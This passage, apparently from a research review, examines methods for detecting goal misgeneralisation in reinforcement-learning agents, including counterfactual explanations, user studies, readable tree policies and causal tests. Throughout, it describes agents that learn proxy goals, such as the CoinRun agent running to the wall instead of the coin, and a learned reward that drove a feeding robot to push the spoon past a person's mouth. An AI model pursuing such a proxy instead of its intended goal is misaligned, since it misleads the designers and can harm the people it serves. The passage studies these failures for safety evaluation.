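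(φ′ · Kφ) / (φ · Kφ).

K is a table of numbers that measure how strongly training on one feature affects the value of another. The table is the same for all agents.

In Brown and Young's fitted model, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 63% of the goal's value and a red ring only 25%. After training on a red diamond, a blue diamond has 42% and a red ring 47%. This is because the fitted number for crosses is 8.9, compared with 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. In cross-validation, the model's average prediction error (KL divergence) was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for assuming all outcomes were equally likely. Scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices had an error of 0.092, so the model left a fair amount of the behaviour unexplained.

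Shape may not be the proxy in other environments. The maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines usually followed colour rather than shape. Brown and Young used only one type of network and one training algorithm, and trained each agent only once. Their results are more useful as a reason to test both features than for predicting which one an agent will follow.

In agents trained in two stages, preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued it more and learned less about the new feature. An investigator who considered only the most recent reward could therefore miss a proxy from an earlier stage. For example, an agent trained to find red crosses and then black rings might still detour to a cross.

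### Reading the rule instead of testing it

Researchers can sometimes read a faulty policy directly. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree as the policy. Each split in the tree checks one feature of the agent's surroundings, and each leaf gives an action. The case study uses DistShift, a small grid world where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved.

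The tree solved the task with rules that did not properly describe it. The agent had learned not to step into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which in effect made it follow the wall, but it had not learned to go around lava. Anyone who read the tree could therefore predict that the agent would fail in a different layout. When the experimenters moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, and so did neural-network policies trained on the same task. A tree retrained with the goal and lava in random places solved the changed levels.

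The case study calls this fault goal misgeneralisation, but by the definitions used here it may be a capability failure. Even if the agent's proxy was to follow the wall, which it kept doing, it got stuck and so was not navigating competently. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, still avoided enemies and obstacles on its way to the wrong place.

Unlike the tests described so far, reading a tree covers situations that nobody has thought of trying, but only if the tree is the policy itself. A common alternative is to train a neural network and then fit a tree to imitate it, but the tree may behave differently from the network. In two of the five control tasks in the same study, the imitation trees scored far below the neural network, although in the other three they came close to it or slightly beat it. Training a tree directly avoids this loss because there is no conversion.

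Readable policies are also limited to fairly simple tasks. SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average and did roughly as well as neural networks in several grid worlds. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the tree scored −57, compared with 241 for a neural network. In CoinRun, a tree would have to branch on individual pixels, which would probably make it no easier to understand than a network. The DistShift tree made the fault easy to see, but the environment's creators had designed it to test for this kind of failure, so readers knew what to look for.

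### Misses and false alarms

None of these experiments shows how often a method would detect goal misgeneralisation in an agent whose goal is unknown. To measure this, researchers would need to apply the method to a set of policies without knowing which ones misgeneralise. They would then count the misgeneralising policies it missed and the sound policies it wrongly flagged. A brief search found no such test of a method based on counterfactual explanations.

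The *ReCCoVER* experiments rightly tested both faulty and corrected policies, but only two of each, and the experimenters knew which were faulty. The method detected both faults and raised no false alarms. A method that detects only a quarter of such faults would detect both about 6% of the time, so this result is compatible with a wide range of detection rates. The experimenters had also created the faults, which were cases of causal confusion, by scrambling a feature. Proxies that arise by themselves in training may be harder to find.

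Other figures can be mistaken for detection rates. Huber and colleagues measured how many of their generated pictures were valid, but a valid picture can still fail to distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. Brown and Young's 89.73% measures how consistent an agent's choices are.

Suitable agents already exist. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with the share of distinguishing levels ranging from zero to 100%, so their collection includes both agents that misgeneralise and agents that don't. Brown and Young's agents come with records of their choices between 276 pairs of objects, so an investigator could check whether the proxy a method identifies matches those choices. A mouse that finds the cheese in half of its possible positions is neither clearly sound nor clearly faulty. To score a method on such cases, researchers would have to set a threshold in advance or use the method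 to predict the positions in which the mouse will fail.

Researchers would also have to decide who or what judges the agent. Most methods for generating counterfactual states return a picture or a list of changed features, and a person then has to work out what it shows about the agent, so the methods' detection rate depends partly on that person. Olson and colleagues came closest to measuring this in 2021, when they tested whether counterfactual pictures helped people without machine-learning expertise identify a flawed agent.

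## Can people shown counterfactuals recognise a faulty agent?

In 2021, Olson and colleagues asked 60 people who were not experts in machine learning to say which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty. Most people shown counterfactual frames from the researchers' generator could do so. These frames helped a great deal, while the nearest recorded frames did not. Four later experiments on other tasks had weaker or mixed results.

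### The agent that could not see its ship

In Space Invaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen, shelters behind barriers and shoots at approaching aliens. Olson and colleagues trained two agents to play it, one normally and one with the part of the screen containing the ship masked, so that its input never showed where the ship was. After long training, the two had almost the same average score, and people could not pick out the faulty one by watching it play. Other faults the researchers tried were too obvious. An agent given only half of the screen as input stayed in that half, and one whose input left out bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers.

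Each participant played the game for five minutes and then watched a video of each agent playing a full episode. The experimenters told participants that one agent's sensors were malfunctioning, and asked which agent it was and what it couldn't see: the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Participants then examined 20 moments, ten from each agent. For each moment, they saw the original frame, a counterfactual frame and an image highlighting the differences, and ticked the objects they thought the agent was paying attention to. Finally, they saw a chart of their total ticks for each agent and answered the original questions again.

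Half of the participants saw generated frames. The other half saw the closest recorded frame in which the agent had taken a different action.

| 30 people in each group | Chose the faulty agent | Chose the sound agent | Couldn't tell | Named the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames: before | 17 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Generated frames: after | 27 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Recorded frames: before | 19 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
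| Recorded frames: after | 14 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

With generated frames, the share of people who identified the faulty agent rose from 57% to 90%, and 60% could name the fault. With recorded frames, that share fell from 63% to 47%, and 17% named the fault. Olson and colleagues write in one passage that both groups improved significantly, but their tables and later discussion give a decline for recorded frames. The decline could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The number of wrong answers didn't change, so the recorded frames seem to have made some people unsure rather than mistaken.

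The recorded frames may have helped a few people, even though 17% is only slightly above the 12.5% expected from guessing both the agent and the fault at random. Before the explanations, none of the 60 participants had named the fault, whereas random guessing would have produced seven or eight correct answers. People probably found it hard to believe that an agent could play well without seeing its own ship.

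### Why the generated frames helped

In the generated frames for the faulty agent, the ship never moved, so someone who looked at ten of them could notice that only other objects changed. The recorded frames often differed from the original in many ways at once. Some had many more or fewer aliens, and some came from just after the game had reset. The faulty agent couldn't see its ship, but the ship had moved in at least one of its recorded frames, which hid the fault that participants were looking for.

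Closeness therefore mattered more than realism. In a separate study, Olson and colleagues had 30 people rate the realism of 30 frames on a scale of 1 to 6. Real frames scored 4.97 on average, generated frames 4.00, and frames from a simplified version of the generator 1.93. Yet in the main experiment, people learned less from real, recorded frames than from generated frames with visible flaws.

However, most of the generated frames may have been invalid, meaning that they didn't make the agent take the requested action. In Huber and colleagues' later tests, only 17% to 18% of the generator's frames for these two agents were valid. If the frames in the user study were typical, three or four of the 20 were valid. People could still find the fault because they only had to notice which object never changed, and Huber and colleagues suggest that the generator is good at leaving irrelevant objects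 unchanged. Invalid frames would be much less useful for working out how an object has to change before the agent acts differently.

The experimenters also tuned the generator separately for the faulty agent. The weight λ controls how much the generator relies on the new action probabilities, and they set it to 100 instead of the 50 they used for most agents so that the changes would be easy to see. An investigator who didn't know which agent was faulty would have had no reason to choose a different λ for it.

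### A missing input is not a wrong goal

The study did not test whether people can recognise an agent that pursues the wrong goal, because both agents had learned to score points in Space Invaders and one of them lacked a piece of information. The two tasks do overlap. The CoinRun agent largely ignored the coin, so someone looking at its counterfactual frames might notice that the coin never changed. But they would learn only that the agent wasn't after the coin, not whether it was heading for the wall or just running right. The agent in the game of keys and chests didn't ignore either object. It collected keys and opened chests, but valued keys too much.

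Participants also had more help than a real investigator would. They knew that exactly one of the two agents was faulty, and they chose the fault from a list of four. Someone checking a single agent before release wouldn't know whether it had a fault, and it might have learned a proxy goal that nobody had thought of. Since no participant saw two sound agents, we can't tell how often people would have reported a fault that wasn't there.

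### Agents with different goals

A 2023 study by Huber and colleagues comes closer to the problem of recognising a goal. They trained three Pac-Man agents that could all see the whole playing field but received different rewards. Pac-Man eats pills while avoiding ghosts, and a power pill briefly turns the ghosts blue so that he can eat them. One agent received the game's usual rewards, which are highest for eating blue ghosts. Another received rewards only for eating power pills, and the third a small reward for every step it survived.

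The researchers recruited 90 people online and analysed the answers of 81. For each agent, participants saw five typical moments and the action the agent took in each. A control group of 30 saw only these. The others also saw a counterfactual frame for each moment, with a slider that gradually turned the original into the changed version. These frames came from Olson and colleagues' generator for 28 people and from Huber and colleagues' own for 23. Participants then chose up to two objects as the most important to the agent's strategy. They earned a point if they chose the right object and no wrong one, though they could also choose Pac-Man without losing the point.

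On average, the control group scored 0.8 out of three points, the group shown Olson and colleagues' frames scored 1.18, and the group shown the new frames scored 1.65. The difference between the control group and the group shown the new frames was significant (p = 0.001). This is the best evidence that counterfactual states can help people see what an agent is pursuing, although participants shown the new frames still got almost half of the agents wrong on average.

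The analysis excluded seven of the 30 people recruited to see the counterfactual frames, but nobody from the control group. One reason for exclusion was never looking at those frames, which couldn't apply to the control group. Removing inattentive people from only some of the groups may have exaggerated the benefit of seeing the frames.

Participants also chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. Counterfactual frames made no significant difference. Huber and colleagues explain that this choice requires understanding the game as well as the agent. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts. Similarly, someone might recognise that an agent collects keys but not realise that this is harmful in a maze with few chests.

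In 2023, Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER, their method of searching reachable states for counterfactuals, and found a similar gap between predicting an agent's actions and understanding its preferences. They recruited 153 people and analysed the 121 who passed attention checks. The task used the grid world in which an agent has to shoot a dragon. One agent took long detours to avoid the penalty for chopping down walls, while the other chopped through them to finish quickly. For each agent, participants studied ten states with two counterfactuals each, then predicted its action in ten more states without explanations.

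The 63 people who saw RACCER's counterfactuals predicted 76.19% of the actions correctly, compared with 70.94% for the 58 who saw counterfactuals from Huber and colleagues' method (p = 0.0185), a difference of about one answer in 20. But when asked which agent would keep costs down and which would finish quickly, the RACCER group was right only 53.17% of the time and the other group 58.62%. That difference was not significant, and guessing would give 50%. Because every group saw explanations, we also can't tell whether either method helped.

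The agents' preferences differed most clearly at walls, so someone who understood those preferences could have answered both questions. Many participants seem instead to have learned what the agents did in particular kinds of situation. The test states came from the same selection of 20 informative moments as the training states, so participants could predict well without an understanding that would carry over to new situations. They would need that understanding to recognise a proxy.

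### Predicting and correcting failures

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested whether people could predict an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Their method pauses the agent partway through an episode, uses a second policy to steer it somewhere it would not normally go, and then lets the original policy take over again. People watch videos of what the agent does from there. The method does not look for the smallest change that would alter the agent's action.

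The experiment used a small grid world with four connected rooms. One group of online participants watched ten random episodes from training. A second group watched episodes containing the moments when the agent most strongly favoured one action. The third watched episodes in which the agent had first been somewhere unfamiliar.

In one task, the agent had learned to reach its destination from the top-left room and usually failed when it started in a different room. Participants saw the beginning of such an episode and had to pick which of three videos showed what the agent really did next. There were ten people in each group. Those who had seen random episodes were correct 4% of the time, those who had seen the strongly favoured moments 14.58%, and those who had seen unfamiliar starts 36.38%. The last group did significantly better than the other two, but guessing would have given 33.3%.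 The ordinary videos seem to have misled people. One of the wrong continuations always reached the destination, and people who had watched the agent succeed ten times would expect it to succeed again.

In the other task, people predicted whether the agent would reach its destination from each of the four rooms. The three groups, with 19, 17 and 21 people, were right between 63% and 69% of the time, with no significant difference between them. Each agent in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, someone who always answered "fail" would have scored about 75%, better than any of the groups.

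Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. The same assumption would lead someone to trust an agent that had always collected the coin in training. But the agents in the experiment may just have got lost in the new rooms, which would be a capability failure. The experiment did not test whether people could recognise an agent that competently went to the wrong place.

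Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, asked whether counterfactuals help people diagnose a failure after it has happened. ACTER looks for different actions, rather than different inputs, that would have prevented a failure such as a car crash. If the crash occurs in state xₙ, after the actions A = (aₙ₋ₖ, …, aₙ₋₁), the method goes back to state xₙ₋ₖ and searches for another sequence A* that avoids the crash when all the other cars behave as they did the first time. Among the sequences that work, it favours those that change few actions, change recent ones, and would probably still avoid the crash if the other cars behaved differently.

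With k = 5, the method found at least one such sequence for 89% of 247 crashes in a simulated motorway. It usually gave more than one, because a driver might prefer slowing down to changing lanes, or the reverse. When the behaviour of the other cars varied, these sequences avoided the crash with an average probability of 0.85.

In the user study, 60 people each saw ten crashes with explanations. One group saw full counterfactuals, which showed which earlier action to change and what the car should have done instead, while the other group saw only which action to change. Everyone then saw nine new crashes without explanations and had to identify the action responsible and correct it. The full-counterfactual group identified the action in 42.59% of cases and corrected the failure in 17.03%, compared with 42.22% and 18.5% for the other group. Knowing the alternative action therefore made no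 measurable difference. Both groups saw some explanation, so the study doesn't show whether either kind is better than none.

Even if people had done better, they would have learned how to prevent a crash, not why the agent caused it. A car that should have slowed down may have been pursuing speed as a proxy goal, or it may have misjudged the distance, and slowing down would prevent the crash in both cases.

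### A network in place of a reader

In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) gave their explanations to a neural network to avoid the cost of a user study. They explained a reward function rather than a policy. When a task is too complicated for designers to write a reward function by hand, they often train one from human examples, and it may then reward the wrong things. Each explanation consists of two short sequences of states and actions that start in the same state, with the average reward for each. For example, a car might receive 4 for driving straight on and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, which suggests that the function penalises swerving.

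The method chooses informative pairs of sequences by adding up their scores on six criteria, with adjustable weights. The two sequences should receive clearly different rewards, resemble each other, be short, start at an important moment, differ from earlier examples, and include behaviour that an agent trained on the reward could plausibly produce. One algorithm searches a tree of possible sequences for the pair with the highest total. A faster one departs from the original sequence for a few steps and then follows the trained policy.

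The test environment was a burning building in which an agent rescues people and fights the fire. The network that stood in for a human reader received 46 features of each sequence, such as the average distance from a particular object. It learned from 800 explanations to predict the rewards. If R is the reward function, M the network's prediction, and t and t′ the original and the counterfactual sequence, part of its training minimised

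[(M(t) − M(t′)) − (R(t) − R(t′))]².

One part of the training rewarded the network for explaining the difference between the two sequences, as a person comparing them might. The other part rewarded it for predicting each value separately. On new examples, the correlation between predicted and actual rewards was at most 0.60. The network learned most from the tree search's explanations and much less from randomly chosen pairs.

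This shows that the explanations contain usable information about the reward function. Researchers can also use a network to compare far more explanations than people could read. To see which criteria mattered, Wehner and colleagues generated 30 sets of 1,000 explanations, weighting the criteria differently in each set. The network tended to learn more when a clear difference in reward was given more weight. Favouring short sequences made little difference or even hindered learning, but the researchers warn against assuming the same of people, who can keep track of only a few features at once.

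People could learn more or less than the network's score suggests. The network had 800 examples, while Olson and colleagues' participants saw only 20, and it didn't have to identify the relevant features. But a person knows what a fire is and might understand the purpose of a rescue from a single pair. Wehner and colleagues tested only one reward function in one environment, and they call for a study with people.

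Their method could expose a wrongly specified reward. In the Montezuma's Revenge experiment, a pair of sequences might have shown that standing at the top of the ladder earned more than going on to the key. In CoinRun, however, the reward function was correct and the fault was in the policy, so explaining the reward would not have revealed the problem.

The more recent *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to help the reader instead of replacing them. It connects the model to several explanation tools for an agent that controls the water levels in a set of tanks. An engineer can ask, for instance, what would have happened if the agent had behaved more conservatively. The system translates "conservatively" into a sequence of smaller adjustments to the pumps, simulates the result and describes it in words. It chose the right tool for 96.7% of questions.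 That figure measures how well the system interpreted questions, so it doesn't show how well an engineer understood the agent after reading the answers.

### What makes an explanation mislead

The choice of moments can mislead people even if every explanation is accurate. Frost and colleagues' participants did worst after seeing typical episodes from training, and seeing the moments when the agent most strongly favoured one action didn't help enough. Most of the other studies also relied on automatic rules for finding important moments. Gajcin and Dusparic had to modify such a rule for their RACCER study because it mostly selected states in which the agent should shoot. A moment can be important to the agent's behaviour but useless for detecting goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, for example, the moment just before the agent reaches the coin is an obvious choice, but when the coin is beside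 the wall, the agent's behaviour fits both the intended goal and the proxy.

Summaries can help people notice a pattern that no single case reveals. In Olson and colleagues' study, one participant suspected that the faulty agent couldn't see the barriers, because the barriers were more damaged on the side facing the ship. The participant changed their mind after a chart of their own judgements showed that they had ticked the barriers for that agent almost every time. In preliminary tests, people who could return to individual examples or rewatch the videos were overwhelmed by the amount of information. But everyone in the final study saw a chart, so we can't separate its effect from that of the counterfactual frames. A chart of people's own judgements will also preserve any mistake they make consistently.

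People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helped them. All 60 participants in Olson and colleagues' study said the explanations were useful, but among the 30 who saw recorded frames, fewer identified the faulty agent afterwards than before. In Huber and colleagues' study, people who saw counterfactual frames understood the agents better than the control group did but were no more satisfied, and some of them complained about visual flaws in the frames.

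The most worrying possibility is that counterfactuals make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the ACTER study, people who had seen full counterfactuals reported significantly more confidence in their understanding (p = 0.0342) but did no better on the test. Gajcin and Dusparic compare this to the false confidence that Celar and Byrne (2023) found in people predicting the decisions of other kinds of AI system. The evidence from ACTER is fairly weak, because confidence was one of eight ratings and the reported p-values aren't corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants also rated their confidence in general, not in each answer, so the study can't show whether they were surest when they were wrong.

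False confidence could be worse than no explanation for someone deciding whether to release an agent. A safer procedure would be to ask people to predict what the agent will do in a situation where pursuing the intended goal and pursuing the proxy lead to different behaviour, such as a level with the coin away from the wall, and then run the agent there. If the predictions are wrong, the explanations have failed, even if people found them convincing.

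## What can be tested when the causal structure is unknown?

Anyone with a copy of the CoinRun policy can edit an image of the game and measure how the policy responds, without a causal graph of the game. They do need a graph to determine which images can occur in play, whether the coin causes the reward or only appears alongside whatever does, and what else would change if someone moved the coin in the game itself.

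### One agent in three games

Consider again the corridor in which a wall W and a coin C are always at the same end, and take the agent that runs to the wall, A = W. At least three level-building programs would produce the same training levels. Each begins by drawing a side U at random:

- The *separate* program places the two objects independently of each other, so C = U and W = U.
- The *wall-first* program places the wall and then puts the coin beside it, so W = U and C = W.
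- The *coin-first* program places the coin and then builds the wall behind it, so C = U and W = C.

Suppose the wall and the coin are on the right, and we reach into the program and set the coin's side to the left. With the separate or the wall-first program, the wall stays where it was and the agent still runs right. With the coin-first program, the wall moves too, and the agent turns round. Over many levels, this gives:

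| Level program | Position of the wall when we set the coin to the left | Chance that the agent runs left | Total effect of the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | either side | 1/2 | 0 |
| Wall-first | either side | 1/2 | 0 |
| Coin-first | left | 1 | 1 |

The *total effect* in the last column is

P(A = left | do(C = left)) − P(A = left | do(C = right)).

By this measure, the agent is insensitive to the coin in two of the games and completely sensitive to it in the third, although its policy is the same in all three.

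To measure the *direct effect*, we set the wall as well and change only the coin. For either position w of the wall, the difference

P(A = left | do(C = left, W = w)) − P(A = left | do(C = right, W = w))

is 0 for the wall-follower and 1 for an agent that runs to the coin, whichever program builds the levels. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use a medical example of the same distinction. Fruit protects sailors from scurvy only by raising their intake of vitamin C, so it has a total effect on their health but no direct one.

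Editing only the coin in the picture measures its direct effect on the policy, because everything else the policy sees, including the wall, stays the same. Moving the coin in the game's state measures its total effect, because the game then redraws whatever depends on the coin. Atrey and colleagues had good reasons for changing the game's state instead of the pixels, but an investigator who does so has to record what else changed.

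The direct effect of a feature can depend on where we hold the other features fixed. If the wall replaces the marker in the earlier example, the two-cue agent runs left only when the coin and the wall are both on the left. Moving the coin to the left then changes the agent's direction only if the wall is on the left.

A designer needs the direct effect to tell whether the agent has learned a proxy, and the total effect to tell whether it will collect coins in the next batch of levels. With the coin-first program, the wall-follower would always reach the coin, and its fault would appear only after someone changed the program.

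*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2021) applied this kind of test to trained agents. A reward pill lay at one end of a T-shaped maze, and the floor was either grass or sand. The first agent had trained only in mazes where the floor type revealed the pill's side, and the second in all four combinations of floor and side. In mazes like the first agent's, both agents found the pill at least 98.7% of the time. When the experimenters set the pill's side independently of the floor, the first agent found it only about half the time, while the second still found it 99.6% of the time.

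In training, a hidden variable had determined both the floor and the pill's side. The experimenters didn't need to model this variable, because they removed its influence on the pill's side by setting the side themselves. But they did need to think of the floor as a possible influence on the agent. Déletang and colleagues warn that finding out what is guiding an agent can be much harder than finding out that the reward is not.

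### Policies with memory or a narrow view

We can query a policy without a causal graph only if we control all of its inputs. If the policy has a memory, its input is in effect the whole sequence of frames it has seen. We can still feed it an altered sequence and record its action. But if we move a coin in the first frame, the agent might walk somewhere else and see different frames from then on. We need the game, or a model of it, to know which frames would follow the altered one.

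Another experiment by Déletang and colleagues shows how easily an observer can mistake an agent's use of its environment for memory. Two agents, one with an internal memory and one without, were each shown a grass or sand tile at the start of a wide corridor. The tile indicated which way to turn at the far end, but it was out of view by then because the agents could see only one square around themselves. Both agents reached the correct end at least 97.7% of the time.

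The experimenters then pushed each agent to the opposite side of the corridor shortly before the turn. The agent with a memory still reached the correct end 99.6% of the time. The other agent did so in 10.7% of runs when the tile was grass and 0.4% when it was sand. It had been walking along a different wall for each tile and using its position as a reminder.

The tile has almost the same total effect on the final turn in both agents. In one, the effect passes through the agent's memory, and in the other through its position in the corridor. If we queried the memoryless agent with single frames, we would correctly find that its turn depends on the nearest wall, but we wouldn't learn that it was near that wall because of the tile.

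An agent's narrow view can also make a test uninformative. If we move an object that the agent can't see and the agent's action stays the same, we still don't know whether the agent would pursue the object once it came into view.

### Copying an expert for the wrong reason

In CoinRun, the designers know that the coin causes the reward. In *imitation learning*, where a network learns to predict an expert's actions from recordings, designers may not know which features were the expert's reasons for acting. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two networks that learn to drive. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, and the other gets the same images with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded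 driver's actions well. It fails on the road because the light doesn't come on until the network itself brakes.

We could discover that the network relies on the light by switching it on and off in an otherwise unchanged picture. But to call this reliance a fault, we have to know that the light is an effect of braking and not a reason for it.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the input. Imitators given this extra input needed many more demonstrations to do well or failed completely, although all had near-zero error on recordings they had not trained on. In Pong, the imitator given the previous action predicted the expert's actions better than the one without it but scored lower when it played.

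"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" also cites a driving study in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which the researchers had not deliberately added a misleading feature. A network that was given the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than one that wasn't, but drove only about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions.

Their remedy first learns a policy for every candidate causal graph, a step that Gajcin and Dusparic later adapted for *ReCCoVER*. A list G of ones and zeros describes each graph, with a 1 for every feature that has an arrow into the expert's action. One network, f, represents all the policies:

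π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G),

where X ⊙ G sets the excluded features to zero and f learns to predict the expert's action from the rest.

The method then selects a graph in one of two ways:

- **Expert queries.** It collects states by running a mixture of the policies, picks those on which the policies disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. It favours graphs whose policies agree with the answers.
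- **Environment reward.** It runs π_G for an episode and records the total reward R_G. The likelihood of a graph is proportional to exp(R_G).

Testing every graph would take too long, so the method gives each feature a weight and estimates a graph's score by adding the weights of its features. This estimate could be wrong if two features were useful only together.

In the two control tasks, both ways of selecting a graph identified the correct one. Within tens of episodes, selection by reward nearly matched the performance of an imitator that had never seen the misleading feature. Selection by expert queries earned more reward than DAgger, a standard way of correcting imitators by asking the expert, and used far fewer queries. In all three Atari games, selection by reward also helped, but expert queries did not.

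The reward test works because the previous action is no longer the expert's once the imitator is in control, which breaks the misleading correlation. The test doesn't help in CoinRun, where playing never separates the coin from the wall. The method couldn't distinguish a policy that sees only the coin from one that sees only the wall unless someone changed the levels.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that uses the experimenter's ability to set a system's starting state. The algorithm masks misleading features without querying an expert, using a reward function or knowing the causal graph. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm never masks a feature that influences the expert, and applies it to two simple control tasks. For CoinRun, the closest equivalent would be to start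 levels with the coin and the wall in different places.

De Haan and colleagues also assume that the expert's reasons are the same in every state. Gajcin and Dusparic object that arm pain should influence the treatment of an arm injury but not of a heart attack.

### When the reward itself is a guess

Designers can train a reward function on people's preferences. A person compares two sequences of behaviour, and the training assumes that the probability of preferring B to A is

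exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r adds up the rewards along a sequence. The learned reward can then rely on a proxy before any agent has trained on it.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in three simulated robot tasks. They generated preferences from a known reward function, trained a new reward function on more than 52,000 comparisons, and then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

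| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In each task, the learned reward scored the unsuccessful robot higher than the successful one, so the failures were not due to poor training of the robot. In almost every example of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore favoured reducing the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and even behind the person's head.

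Features that had no influence on the true reward made the problem worse. In the reaching task, success fell almost steadily as their number grew. Hiding features that did influence the true reward also did harm.

Tien and colleagues distinguish their result from goal misgeneralisation, in which the correct reward is available throughout training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) connects the two by describing the CoinRun agent as a case of causal confusion that leads to an incorrect goal. The same correlation can distort either the reward or the policy. If it has distorted the reward, a reward-based test such as de Haan and colleagues' may select the faulty policy.

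### Graphs that fit the same data

*Causal discovery* algorithms try to recover a causal graph from data. Without interventions, they mostly look for conditional independence, meaning that one variable provides no further information about another once we know a third. In the scurvy example, fruit affects vitamin C, which affects health. Once we know a sailor's vitamin C intake, we learn nothing more about his health from how much fruit he ate. But the same would be true if both arrows pointed the other way, or if vitamin C intake caused both the others. These three graphs can fit exactly the same observations.

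Two independent causes of the same effect produce a different pattern. If either rain or a sprinkler can wet the grass, and the grass is wet, learning that it rained makes it less likely that the sprinkler was on, even though the two are otherwise unrelated. Observation can therefore identify the direction of some arrows but not others, so a discovery algorithm may have to return a set of graphs.

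The widely used PC algorithm also assumes *faithfulness*, meaning that every conditional independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph rather than from a numerical coincidence. The corridor violates this assumption because the coin and the wall always coincide. Once we know the position of one, the position of the other adds no information about the action. An algorithm that relied on these independences would infer that neither object affects the action, whichever of them the agent follows.

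De Haan and colleagues found the same problem in MountainCar, where a car has to get up a hill. They measured how much information each of three features gave about the expert's action. Each feature alone gave between 0.38 and 0.71 bits. Given the previous state and action, none gave more than 0.03 bits, even though two of them influenced the expert. This happened because the car's previous state almost completely determined its current one.

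Interventions can distinguish causal structures that observation alone cannot. In the corridor, we can tell the three level programs apart without running the agent, by moving each object in turn. If moving the coin also moves the wall, the program is coin-first. If moving the wall also moves the coin, it is wall-first, and if neither moves the other, it is separate. We can also place the coin and the wall at opposite ends of a picture and run the policy to find out which object it follows, but this doesn't show which program built the levels.

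A single intervention may provide only weak evidence if the environment is noisy. Déletang and colleagues placed a red and a blue agent side by side in a corridor, where one led and the other usually copied its step at the same moment. From observation alone, the probability that blue was the leader stayed at 50%. When the experimenters forced red to step left, that probability fell to 36% if blue also stepped left and rose to 82% if blue stepped right. Blue might have stepped left by chance even if it was the leader, so more trials would be needed.

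Researchers have also proposed algorithms that build a causal model of an agent from experiments. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (2021) presents one that discovers when each of the agent's actions is possible and what effects it has. The resulting model is provably sound and complete, but it describes what the agent can do, not which outcome it pursues. An algorithm by Kenton and colleagues comes closer to identifying goals, because it works out which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve. However, it needs experiments in which the system can adapt to the experimenter's changes, which a frozen policy cannot do.

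### Mixed features and hidden causes

So far we have assumed that we can change the coin and the wall separately. When the input is a picture, an investigator may instead use features that a network has learned, and these can mix several objects. Suppose C and W are 1 on the right and −1 on the left, and the network represents them by

z₁ = (C + W)/2 and z₂ = (C − W)/2.

Changing z₁ alone moves both objects. To move only the coin from right to left, we have to change z₁ from 1 to 0 and z₂ from 0 to −1. In the original training levels z₂ is always 0, so representing it would not help a network compress pictures of those levels. The feature that would separate the goal from the proxy may therefore be missing from the network's representation.

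De Haan and colleagues tested the effect of mixing by rotating the three MountainCar features into new combinations. Scores were worse with the mixed features, falling from −137 to −145 for selection by reward and from −140 to −165 for expert queries.

Their Atari experiments used a network that compressed each frame into 30 or 50 numbers, with training that encouraged each number to represent a separate aspect of the picture. They trained it on frames from both random play and the expert. In Pong, the method correctly treated the ball and paddles as relevant and the displayed previous action as irrelevant. It may not work as well for every picture, because the training encouraged the features to separate but did not guarantee it.

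Hidden common causes create a different error when we learn from records. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who senses that a patient's condition is severe and so prescribes an aggressive treatment. The severity affects both the treatment and the outcome, but the records don't show it.

Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose half of all patients are severe cases, and that doctors treat 80% of these but only 20% of mild cases. Treatment raises the survival rate from 30% to 50% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. In the records, the survival rate is

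0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% for treated patients and
0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 80% = 70% for untreated patients.

If we treated everyone, 70% of patients would survive, compared with 55% if we treated nobody. Both figures are for the same mix of severe and mild cases. The treatment looks harmful in the records because the treated patients were mostly severe cases and the untreated patients were mostly mild ones.

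A hidden common cause can mislead an investigator who tries to infer an expert's reasons, or the effect of moving an object, from recordings alone. Querying a policy avoids this problem if we choose the whole input ourselves, because then no hidden cause can influence both the input and the action.

### Advice without the true equations
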